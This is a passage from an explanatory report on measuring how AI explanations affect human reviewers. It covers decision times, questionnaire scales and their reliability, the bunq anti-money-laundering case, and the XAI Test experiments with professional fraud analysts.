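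The researchers balanced the order of the conditions, and the system had low confidence in half the recommendations in each block. All three kinds of explanation slowed people down compared with having no explanation. Prose added the most time, the structured version added about 42% as much, and the version with the button added about 59% as much. A supplier could therefore advertise that structuring an explanation saves time without mentioning the comparison with no explanation, which is the one that matters to a customer who has none yet.

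People accepted recommendations about 7 percentage points more often with the structured explanation always on than with no explanation or with prose. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants had less time to overthink and relied on the icons, and they warn that this trust may be superficial. They can't tell whether it is, because they recorded whether people accepted each recommendation but not whether accepting it was correct. They also note that people may look at explanations out of curiosity in a lab and spend less time on them in daily life.

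Decision time can show differences in difficulty when accuracy hardly changes. In the alien experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, each additional concept that the rules introduced added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, with no detectable change in accuracy. Participants couldn't answer without the rules, so a longer time was good evidence that the rules were harder to use. A fraud analyst, however, can ignore the list of features and decide from the payment record, so a short time doesn't show that the list was easy to understand.

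### Why averages mislead

Suppose an analyst makes nine decisions in 30 seconds each and a tenth in 330 seconds. The mean is 60 seconds, although no decision took close to 60 seconds. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is 30. Long decisions often raise the mean like this because decision times can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. For the final decisions that Spillner and colleagues recorded, the mean time was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9.

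The median describes a typical case, but a bank deciding how many analysts to employ needs the mean. Ten cases at the median would take 300 seconds, half the time the analyst needed. The bank also needs enough cases that a few long ones don't determine the result.

A log transform reduces the influence of long cases without discarding them. The researcher takes the logarithm of each time, analyses the logarithms and converts the result back. For the ten decisions above, this gives an average (the geometric mean) of about 38 seconds. Differences between logarithms become ratios when converted back, so a change from 5 seconds to 10 counts the same as one from 60 to 120. Spillner and colleagues' model gave a difference of 1.381 in the natural logarithm for text, which they reported as "4.0 times as long" because e to the power of 1.381 is 3.98. Truss and colleagues also reported medians and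 a model on the log scale.

Rank-based tests use only the order of the times. The Mann-Whitney test compares two separate groups, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares paired measurements, such as each analyst's typical time with and without an explanation. In a Mann-Whitney test, the slowest decision gets the same rank whether it took 330 seconds or 3,300. Suppose that with a new explanation nine decisions take 25 seconds and the tenth takes 600. The mean rises from 60 to 82.5 seconds, so the bank pays for more hours, but the median falls from 30 to 25. A rank-based comparison favours the new explanation because a decision made with it is faster than one made without it in 90 of the 100 possible pairs.

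All these methods also have to allow for some reviewers being habitually faster than others. Lage and colleagues subtracted each person's average time from each of their times. Wang and colleagues, and Spillner and colleagues, used mixed-effects models, which estimate a separate baseline for each participant and each case.

### What a fast or slow decision can mean

If analysts decide faster with an explanation, it may have led them straight to the relevant evidence, or they may have stopped checking. If they decide more slowly, they may be scrutinising the case, be confused, or just have more to read.

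Overall accuracy is often not enough to tell which of these readings is right. Spillner and colleagues found that final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. They concluded that the fast participants were taking the task seriously. They may be right, but participants who accepted every suggestion unread would have scored about 73%. The figures also don't show that haste is harmless, since the slow answers may be less accurate only because hard cases take longer.

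Accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong is more informative:

| Time with the explanation | Wrong AI outputs that reviewers catch | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | As many or more | The evidence is easier to find |
| Shorter | Fewer | Reviewers check less |
| Longer | More | Reviewers scrutinise more closely |
| Longer | No more | Reviewers are confused or have more to read |

Reviewers who reject everything will catch every wrong output, so the third row holds only if reviewers don't also reject more correct ones. Two experiments fit the fourth row better. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants with no prior experience of AI who read text explanations switched from their first answer to the AI's in 76.7% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong. They had spent longer on the explanation but could barely tell good advice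 from bad. This comparison is descriptive and rests on a subgroup. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the most forcefully persuasive explanations produced the slowest responses, though the times varied widely. Explanations in general made participants rely more on the AI, mostly when its prediction was wrong, and hardly changed accuracy.

A record of whether reviewers opened the source evidence can also help explain a change in decision time. Suppose the list cuts the bank's median time from 60 seconds to 35. If analysts still open the customer's payment history in 90% of cases, they are probably finding what they need sooner. If they open it in only 40%, they are saving time by skipping it. That could be harmless if the list repeats the relevant facts from the history, so the record can supplement accuracy on wrong outputs but can't replace it.

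The bank should also break times down by case difficulty, graded by someone other than the reviewer under test. One of the healthcare studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues took its difficulty scores from other healthcare providers. If an explanation cuts the time on easy cases from 40 seconds to 20 but leaves hard cases at two minutes, the analysts are probably still adjusting their effort to the case. If easy and hard cases both take 20 seconds, the analysts may be approving the AI's proposals without checking them.

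### The bunq and Deeploy case

*Deeploy*, a case study on the UK government's website dated December 2023, makes a much larger claim, that making an AI model explainable at Bunq, a Dutch online bank, cut the time per case by almost 90%. Deeploy is a start-up whose software runs and monitors AI models. Bunq's model flags transactions that may involve money laundering. An analyst checks every flag and either reports the transaction to the authorities or clears it and records why the flag was false. With each flag, the analyst sees the ten attributes that contributed most to the risk score, calculated with SHAP. According to the case study, analysts finished their research much sooner because they understood how to interpret the model's output.

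A 90% cut would reduce a half-hour investigation to three minutes. The experiments above, in which explanations slowed people down, don't rule this out. Their participants already had the evidence in front of them, whereas a money-laundering analyst may have to search for it, and a good list could shorten that search considerably.

But the case study gives no starting time, no number of analysts or cases, and no description of a comparison group. It also reports that more accurate models cut the time spent on false alarms by about 80%, and that feedback from analysts improved the models "drastically". Better models can lower the average decision time without anyone working faster. Suppose clear-cut flags take 3 minutes and ambiguous ones 33. If better models reduce the ambiguous share from a half to a tenth, the mean falls from 18 minutes to 6, a cut of two thirds in which the explanations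 played no part.

To attribute any change in decision time to the explanation, bunq would have to keep the model fixed and vary only whether analysts see the list. Each analyst could work some shifts with the risk score alone and others with the score and the list, in random order, on randomly assigned flags. bunq would time each case from when the analyst opens the flag to the final decision, including work in other systems. The measured time would also have to include any wait for the explanation, since the case study lists as a limitation that analysts "don't get an explanation right away".

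Bunq would then need to know, for both conditions, what share of truly suspicious transactions analysts reported and what share of false alarms they cleared. Both figures matter because an analyst can save time by reporting every flag or by clearing every flag. The case study gives neither. According to the case study, experts examine a small sample of transactions the model did not flag, but this checks what the model missed, not the analysts' decisions on flags.

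A timer can't detect the kind of failure that a regulator found at bunq. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced a €2.6 million penalty for serious deficiencies in bunq's money-laundering controls between January 2021 and May 2022. Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025) reports that the central bank examined four high-risk customer files and found that bunq had not sufficiently followed up alerts. Bunq has objected to the decision. Neither account connects the failures to explanations of AI decisions, and four files chosen for their risk can't show how often analysts went wrong.

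To check whether the analysts' decisions were correct, a second team would have to reinvestigate a random sample of flags from each condition without seeing the original decisions. The sample would have to be large. If 2% of the flags that analysts clear are truly suspicious, a recheck of 100 cleared flags would find about two, too few to reliably distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate.

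## How are questionnaires on usefulness and clarity built and checked?

Accuracy and decision time don't show what a reviewer thinks of an explanation. To learn that, evaluators have to ask, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. A questionnaire starts from constructs, which are the qualities it is meant to measure. An analyst at the bank could hold at least five separate opinions about the list of features that raised a fraud score:

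| Construct | What it concerns | Possible item |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the analyst can tell what the list means | "I understood every entry in the list." |
| Sufficient detail | Whether the list leaves out something the analyst wants to know | "The list contained enough detail." |
| Usefulness | Whether the list helps with the task | "The list helped me decide this case." |
| Satisfaction | Whether the analyst is content with the list | "I was satisfied with the list." |
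| Trust | Whether the analyst is willing to rely on the AI | "I would rely on the fraud score in cases like this." |

An analyst may fully understand "device new to the account" but find it useless because the payment record already shows it. Trust differs from the other four because it concerns the AI more than the list, and a higher trust rating isn't always better. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, point out that people should trust a system less if its explanation shows that it made a correct decision for the wrong reasons.

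Researchers have not agreed on how to define these constructs, so Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues argue for "atomic" properties, each narrow enough to define and measure separately.

### One question per item

Suppose the bank asks its analysts to rate this statement: "The clear and detailed explanation helped me trust the system and decide faster." The statement combines trust and speed, so an analyst who decided faster but trusted the score less can't answer accurately. Its wording also takes for granted that the explanation was clear and detailed, which is what the bank is trying to find out. The bank can fix both problems by splitting the statement into the separate items in the table and adding "The list helped me decide faster". It can then check the answers to that last item against measured decision times.

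Published questionnaires have similar faults. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023), in *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, asked 38 students to rate the statement "I am confident in the tool. I think it works well", and 65.8% agreed. A student who thought the tool worked well but lacked confidence in it could not express both opinions. The students were also asked whether the explanations had helped them understand how decision trees work, and 86.8% agreed. The paper counts this as evidence of satisfaction with its own evaluation software, which is a different subject.

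Averaging can also hide differences between separate constructs. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) averages three items into a score for satisfaction with an AI agent. One item is about the agent's explanations, and the other two are about whether participants enjoyed the agent and the collaboration. If worse explanations lowered the first rating by three points and didn't change the others, the score would fall by only one point.

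### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Evaluators usually put several items to reviewers for each construct, because a person can misread one statement or click the wrong button. Reliability is how consistent the combined score is. Test-retest reliability compares the same people's scores on two occasions. Internal consistency is the extent to which people who give high ratings on one item also give high ratings on the others, and its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

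alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much people's answers differ. Suppose the bank uses four items on usefulness, each with a variance of 1, and the analysts' total scores have a variance of 10. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10), or 0.8.

If the four items were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 4 and alpha would be 0. If every analyst gave the same rating to all four items, the variance would be 16 and alpha would be 1. A variance of 10 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.5 between items. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable alpha.

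Alpha also rises with the number of items. Eight items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.89. Thirty items reach 0.88 even if their average correlation is only 0.2, so a high alpha on a long questionnaire is weak evidence that all the items measure the same thing.

A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the bank's four "usefulness" items ask whether the list was easy to read, well laid out, simply worded and free of jargon. Analysts would probably answer them consistently, giving a high alpha, but the score would measure clarity rather than usefulness. A scale is valid if it measures what its designers intend. Evaluators can ask experts whether the items cover the construct (content validity) and test whether the score differs from scores for other constructs and separates cases that ought to differ (discriminant validity).

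### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers judge goodness with a checklist, without reference to any particular user's situation, and they should not be the people who built the system. Users judge satisfaction after working with the system. The bank's data scientists might tick every box for the fraud list, while the analysts who work through the queue find the list inadequate.

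Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system or process. They drew seven attributes from earlier psychological work: understandability, a feeling of satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. They turned these into nine items, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail".

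They then asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. An item passed if more than half rated it essential or useful. One item, on whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, confused many participants. It was the only item for which agreement meant dissatisfaction, and the researchers dropped it. The remaining eight items form the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for which the researchers report an alpha of 0.86.

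Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad by having eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The researchers concluded that the scale is valid, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The final scale has eight items rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a version with more items or a wider range of answers. Even a clear result would only have shown that people can distinguish a careful explanation from a deliberately poor one, whereas a bank is more likely to be choosing between two competent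 ones.

Later studies have changed the scale in different ways. The first item reads "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works" in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works" in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026). Both studies use five answer options. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) lists seven of the items, uses seven answer options for each and attributes the items to a different framework. A bank therefore can't compare its analysts' average score with a published one unless the wording and answer options match.

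### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted their questionnaire from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item measure from 1986 of how easy a product is to use. By causability they mean how far an explanation gives a person causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Reviewers rate ten statements from 1 to 5, which in paraphrase are:

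1. The data covered every relevant cause that is known, precisely and in fine enough detail.
2. The explanations made sense to me in my job.
3. I could ask for more or less detail.
4. I could follow the explanations without help.
5. The explanations made cause and effect clearer to me.
6. I already knew enough to use the explanations.
7. The explanations were consistent with one another.
8. Most people would soon learn to follow the explanations.
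9. The explanations cited enough outside sources, such as guidelines, for my needs.
10. The explanations reached me promptly and efficiently.

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. In the original paper, one doctor rated a standard heart-disease risk calculator, and the ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. This example shows how to calculate the score, but one person's ratings aren't enough to validate the scale.

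Some items are a poor fit for a fraud team. The first item is about the data and combines coverage, precision and granularity. A fixed list of features would score low on the third item, no matter how clear the list was.

Agreeing with any statement raises the score, so someone who answers "agree" to all ten scores 0.80. The older usability scale alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so the same answers would score 50 out of 100 on it.

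The two scales also have different ranges. The lowest possible causability score is 0.20, and neutral answers throughout give 0.60. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average causability score, a figure that appears to come from the usability scale's average of 68 out of 100. The equivalent position on the causability scale is about 0.74, and using that as the average would still assume that people rate explanations the way they rate products.

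### The survey by Silva and colleagues

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a questionnaire for people without training in AI. It has 30 statements, some new and some drawn from the two scales above and the older usability scale, each with seven answer options. The statements cover transparency, usability and simulatability, which is whether a person could reproduce the AI's reasoning. The researchers reverse the ratings for negative statements, such as "I could not follow the agent's decision-making process", before adding everything up. Scores run from 30 to 210, and neutral answers throughout give 120.

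The 286 online participants answered common-sense questions with help from a virtual agent. Each saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Survey scores correlated with trust in the agent (0.56), which the paper presents as support for the survey's validity. The correlation with accuracy was much weaker (0.15). Participants who saw counterfactual explanations gave the highest average score, 177, and those who saw a table of probabilities gave the lowest, 145.

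People who saw no explanation scored 158 on a survey with statements such as "The explanations were useful". That is well above neutral and above the score for the probability table. They may have been rating the agent's suggestions, or just being agreeable. Either way, much of the score seems to reflect a general impression of the agent, which would also help explain the correlation with trust. *Beyond Satisfaction* avoids the problem by not asking participants who received no explanations to rate statements about the agent.

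Silva and colleagues used the same answers to derive a 14-item version with three subscales, whose alphas range from 0.81 to 0.83. They left its validation to future work.

### Which scales have held up

In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) note that the validation of the System Causability Scale was limited to one small medical pilot. In *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) have since translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts whether each item was necessary. They used the content validity ratio, which subtracts half the panel size from the number of experts who call an item necessary, then divides the result by half the panel size. If 12 of the 15 experts call an item necessary, the ratio is (12 − 7.5)/7.5, or 0.6.

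Attanasio and Mortezapour removed the item about how quickly "most people" would learn to understand the explanations because it scored 0.08, below the minimum of 0.49. The low score isn't surprising, since the item asks reviewers to guess about other people. Five students then thought aloud while completing the remaining nine items, and they understood them. The researchers advise caution because they did not test whether people give the same answers on a second occasion.

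A questionnaire can be reliable and still fail to separate the constructs it is meant to measure. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared two explanations of why an AI had labelled a product review fake or genuine. A language model wrote one explanation, and the other highlighted words in the review. The questionnaire covered six constructs, each with an alpha between 0.71 and 0.88. But satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. Only mental effort was clearly distinct, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with the other constructs.

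Participants in effect gave one overall verdict several times. Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific rating, and they call the differences between constructs provisional. The format may have contributed, since anyone who preferred the written explanation could choose it on every item. The study still supports the claim that people preferred the written explanation, but not separate claims that they found it clearer, more trustworthy and more helpful for decisions.

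Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough recent validation in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. They interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups and had 89 people comment on the wording. They then recruited 1,440 people to rate features that AI systems use in hiring, lending and medicine. They used half of the sample to find which questionnaire items belonged together and the other half to check the result.

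Both halves showed the same two factors: whether people understand what a feature means and how it is measured, and whether they think it belongs in the prediction. A model with a single factor fitted much worse. The scale can therefore record that a person understands "credit score" but objects to its use. People rate their own understanding, and they rate single features before anyone has built a model or an explanation. The bank could use the scale to ask analysts whether they understand "device new to the account", but their answers would not show whether the list helps them.

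Wijekoon and colleagues also followed a formal process to build their scale, and they report that a large pilot supports it. The scale rates a whole interactive session with several explanations, but the bank's analysts see a single fixed list.

For that list, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a reasonable measure of general opinion. None of these studies shows that any scale can separate clarity from usefulness for a particular explanation. A bank that wants to report the two separately should first check that its own analysts answer the two sets of items differently.

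### When to ask

Evaluators can ask for ratings after each case, once at the end, or both. Ratings after each case depend less on memory, and only they show whether analysts found the list just as useful when the fraud score was wrong. But ten items on each of 40 cases would require 400 answers, and tired or bored people tend to click the same option repeatedly. *APOLLO* (2024), a study of warnings about phishing emails, had participants complete two questionnaires for each of four warnings, a manageable number that would become too large if analysts had to do the same for every payment in a shift.

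Silva and colleagues asked two short items with every question and gave the full survey at the end. They left the short items out of their main results because a single item is less reliable than a scale. *How can I choose an explainer?* used a questionnaire of just three items in its tests with fraud analysts.

Answering a questionnaire can also change how people behave afterwards. Silva and colleagues had everyone complete the survey after five practice questions, partly so that participants would think about how useful the explanations were during the main task. A bank that wants to observe normal behaviour should avoid this priming and save longer questionnaires for the end of each condition.

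### Neutral and agreeable answers

An analyst may answer "Neither agree nor disagree" because the list was mediocre, because it was excellent on some cases and useless on others, or because she never read it. A separate option, "I did not use the list", removes the last possibility. Rossberg and colleagues added an item telling people to select "Neutral" and discarded the ratings of those who didn't. They also randomized the order of the items so that no item always came last.

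Employees may hesitate to criticise software their manager chose, but anonymous answers help. Some people also agree with almost any statement, and the standard remedy is to mix favourable and unfavourable ones. This can cause errors, as with the item that confused Hoffman's participants, because a reviewer who misses a "not" gives the opposite of the intended answer.

Comparing each analyst's own ratings of two explanations is often better, because a habit of rating everything a point too high cancels out. When each person sees only one explanation, a baseline rating serves a similar purpose. Silva and colleagues used the scores from their practice round as the baseline.

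### Analysing the ratings

Likert ratings are ordinal, meaning the answers have an order but the distances between them may not be equal. Holzinger and colleagues warn about this, although their own score adds the ratings as if the distances were equal. That assumption can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose ten analysts all give explanation A a 4 ("agree"), while six give explanation B a 5 ("strongly agree") and four give it a 2. A has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.8. But if the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is really twice as large as the others, each 5 should count as 6, which raises B's mean to 4.4, above A's.

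The bank should therefore report how many analysts chose each answer. Here, four of the ten disliked B, which cannot be seen from either mean. The rank-based tests used for decision times also work for ratings. Ordinal regression also estimates how an explanation changes the chance of each higher answer, and it can allow for differences between analysts. To study how items relate, Rossberg and colleagues used polychoric correlations, which treat each answer as a rough measure of a continuous underlying opinion. Many researchers average the items of a multi-item scale, which is less risky than averaging answers to a single item, but the conclusion should not depend on it.

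Repeated ratings from one person are not independent evidence. Naveed and colleagues analysed 996 ratings as if they were independent, although each of their 166 participants had supplied six. Their effects were large enough that a correct analysis would probably still find them, but the same mistake could have made smaller effects look much more certain than they were. Rossberg and colleagues, who had three ratings per person, repeated their analysis 500 times, each time using one randomly chosen rating per person, and the results barely changed.

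### What free-text answers add

Written comments can show the bank what to fix, which a usefulness rating of 2 can't. An analyst might write, "It flags a new device for every customer who has just bought a phone." No item covered this problem, and the bank can check it against its records. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral recommend open questions for general insights and closed ones for testing hypotheses. Wachowiak and colleagues also describe interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they use a tool. These can reveal that an analyst misreads an entry without realizing it, which a clarity rating would miss.

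Evaluators summarise comments by sorting them into themes. Ideally, two people do this independently so that their agreement can be measured. The number of comments on a theme is a poor estimate of how common the problem is, because most people write little and those with complaints may write more. Evaluators can turn a problem that comes up often in the comments into a closed item in the next round.

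### Assembling the study

Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral turn these choices into a procedure, with software that generates a template for an online questionnaire. In the planning stage, the evaluator chooses open or closed questions, the participants and the goal of the explanation. The framework lists nine goals, including satisfaction, trust, good decisions and fast decisions. The evaluator should also record the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that nobody can pick the most flattering item afterwards.

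The template has seven sections. At the bank, they could contain:

1. a welcome that states the purpose and how the bank will use the answers;
2. an introduction to the fraud score and the list;
3. a worked example of one payment;
4. a comprehension check, such as asking which feature raised the score most;
5. instructions for the questionnaire;
6. the cases and the items;
7. questions about the analyst, such as years of experience.

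The comprehension check separates people who dislike an explanation from those who never learned to read it. In one of the paper's two trial studies, 47 students started and only the 38 who passed the check continued. Excluding those who fail makes the ratings easier to interpret, but can also make them too favourable. If a fifth of the bank's analysts misread the list in daily work, a study that excludes them will overstate how clear it is. The bank should therefore report the failure rate next to the ratings.

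## What happened when explanations were tested on professional fraud analysts?

Researchers have tested explanations twice on the same three professional fraud analysts, and neither experiment showed that explanations improved their decisions. Both used real payments to a large online retailer and the model that already scored those payments for fraud. In the first experiment (2021), the analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the model's score nor an explanation. In the second (2024), they were more accurate with the score than without it, and explanations slowed them down. The results differ largely because of the mix of payments the researchers selected.

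### The XAI Test procedure

Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, call their method XAI Test. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, they start from six hypotheses:

1. The model's score improves analysts' performance compared with the payment data alone.
2. Explanations improve it compared with the data alone, the data and score, or both.
3. Different explanation methods affect performance differently.
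4. Analysts perceive the methods differently.
5. Explanations make analysts agree with one another more often.
6. The model's score makes them agree more often.

The experiment had three stages, each of which gave the analysts more information. First they approved or refused 200 payments using only the payment data, such as the shipping address and the time since the customer's last transaction. Then they decided another 200 using the model's score as well. In the last stage they also saw an explanation of the score, and they decided 300 payments for each of three explanation methods. All the payments had scores that didn't clearly indicate whether they were fraudulent, because software handles most of the others automatically.

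The methods were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which works on models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each tree and credits every change in the prediction to the feature the tree checked at that point. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. All three methods used this format, so the layout could not favour any of them.

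The score-only stage is the control for the explanations because it differs from the last stage only in lacking them. Comparing the last stage with the data-only stage would mix the effect of the explanations with the effect of the score.

Jesus and colleagues recorded accuracy, recall, the false positive rate and decision time. After each payment shown with an explanation, the analysts also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the explanation covered all the relevant information, helped them decide faster, and was useful for the decision.

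The researchers analyzed right and wrong decisions with the chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the conditions made no difference. For times and ratings, they used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the Mann-Whitney test to more than two groups. They then compared pairs of conditions, using the Mann-Whitney test for times and, for ratings, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

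A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had the same effect. When many pairs of conditions are compared, a few small p-values will occur by chance. The Holm-Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

### What the first experiment found

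| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score cut decision time by a quarter, but accuracy fell by 11 points, to about chance level on a sample that was half fraud. Both changes were statistically significant at the researchers' chosen 10% level. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but this difference was not significant. Analysts were faster with every explanation method than with the data alone, but their speed did not differ significantly from their speed with the score alone.

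The drop in accuracy looks less serious once we allow for the share of payments that were fraudulent. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, and the weight on recall is the share of fraud, so we can calculate that share from the published figures. For the data-only stage, 62.0 = f × 35.9 + (1 − f) × 84.3, which gives f = 46%. The share was 53% for the score-only stage and almost exactly half for each explanation method. In the first two stages, the analysts approved about three quarters of the payments and missed most of the fraud, so a sample with more fraud lowered their accuracy.

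If exactly half the cases in every condition had been fraud, accuracy would have been 60.1% with data only, 52.7% with the score and 59.5% with SHAP. The drop from data only to the score would have been 7 points instead of 11, which probably would not have been significant, and the difference between data only and SHAP would have almost disappeared.

Analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, especially on usefulness. They rated LIME significantly worse than the other two methods on helping them decide faster, and they were in fact slowest when using it. Ratings for covering the relevant information did not differ significantly between methods. Usefulness ratings differed significantly across the three methods overall, but not between any two of them. Most answers were near the middle of the scale, and analysts almost never agreed or disagreed strongly.

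Jesus and colleagues suspect that the analysts disliked LIME because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107 features, and its most common one appeared in 45%. When explaining the same score, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared, on average, fewer than a quarter of their listed features.

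### Agreement between analysts and Fleiss' kappa

About an eighth of the payments in each stage went to all three analysts, so that the researchers could measure how often they agreed. Raw agreement is the share of pairs of analysts who gave a payment the same answer. It fell from 77% with data only to 63% with the score. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, fell from 0.41 to −0.02:

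kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict. Chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. If analysts call half of all payments fraudulent, two answers picked at random will match 50% of the time. If they call only a few fraudulent, most random pairs will match because both answers are "legitimate".

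The published figures can be reproduced with a set of 20 payments in which all three analysts approve 9, only one refuses each of 8 others, and two refuse each of the last 3. Each unanimous payment has three agreeing pairs and each split payment has one, so 38 of the 60 pairs agree, or 63.3%. Of the 60 answers, 46 are "legitimate", or 76.7%. Chance agreement is 0.767² + 0.233², or 64.2%, and kappa is (0.633 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642), or −0.02. If half the answers were "legitimate", the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.27.

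Such a small set also makes kappa unstable. If the third analyst had also refused one of the payments that two colleagues refused, kappa would have risen from −0.02 to 0.11. Jesus and colleagues attribute the large drop to the size of the shared set and the high proportion of "legitimate" answers. With explanations, kappa ranged from 0.15 for SHAP to 0.53 for LIME, but with so few shared payments, this is weak evidence that one method made the analysts more consistent than another.

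### How much a study of three analysts can show

Jesus and colleagues used the first two stages to plan the size of the third. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points (this chance is the test's power) at a significance level of 10%, and settled on 300 payments per explanation method. A standard approximation for the number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

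n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.645 comes from a two-sided 10% significance level, and 1.282 comes from 90% power. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 75% takes about 163 decisions per group, while distinguishing 60% from 65% takes about 1,600. A difference one third as large takes almost ten times as many decisions because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

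The experiment used 200 payments in the score-only stage and 300 for each explanation method, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points. The observed gains were smaller, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that explanations made no difference. The experiment could have missed a gain of 5 points, which a bank might well care about.

The 10% significance level makes real effects easier to detect but raises the risk of a false alarm to one in ten when there is no real difference. The drop in accuracy after the score appeared had a p-value of 0.08, so it would not have been significant at the more common 5% level.

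The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, but repeated decisions by one analyst are not. An analyst who distrusts every foreign delivery address will make the same mistake many times. When each person works in only one condition, researchers can estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike one person's results are than results from different people. If three analysts each make 100 decisions and ρ is only 0.02, the design effect is about 3, so the 300 decisions carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

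Each analyst in XAI Test worked in every condition, so habits that stayed the same across conditions largely cancel out of the comparison. Differences in how the three analysts respond to explanations still affect it, and collecting more decisions from them would not show how a fourth analyst would respond.

The fixed order of the stages is harder to correct for. Everyone began with data only and ended with explanations, so practice, boredom and familiarity with the experiment changed along with the information on the screen. Later evidence from professional analysts suggests that practice matters. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency a tool that finds sexual offences likely to share an offender. The analysts used it on up to three real crime series, in the same order. Their ratings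 rose from each session to the next, although the tool did not change. The average time they kept open a window for comparing offenders' behaviour fell from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.6 in the third. The first case was more complex, which explains part of the fall.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing. With three analysts and three explanation methods, the first analyst could see LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter in that order. The second could start with SHAP and the third with TreeInterpreter, and both could continue in the same rotation. Each method would then appear once in each position. The researchers could also have mixed score-only payments into every session.

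### The follow-up experiment

In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, published a second experiment with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods. Jesus and three other members of the original team took part. They chose payments that the analysts had not seen before and brought the task closer to the analysts' daily work:

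| | XAI Test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | About half | 15%, as in the real queue |
| Analysts' options | Approve or refuse | Approve, refuse or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Main measure of correct decisions | Accuracy, recall and false positive rate | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Fake explanations | None | Random and irrelevant ones |
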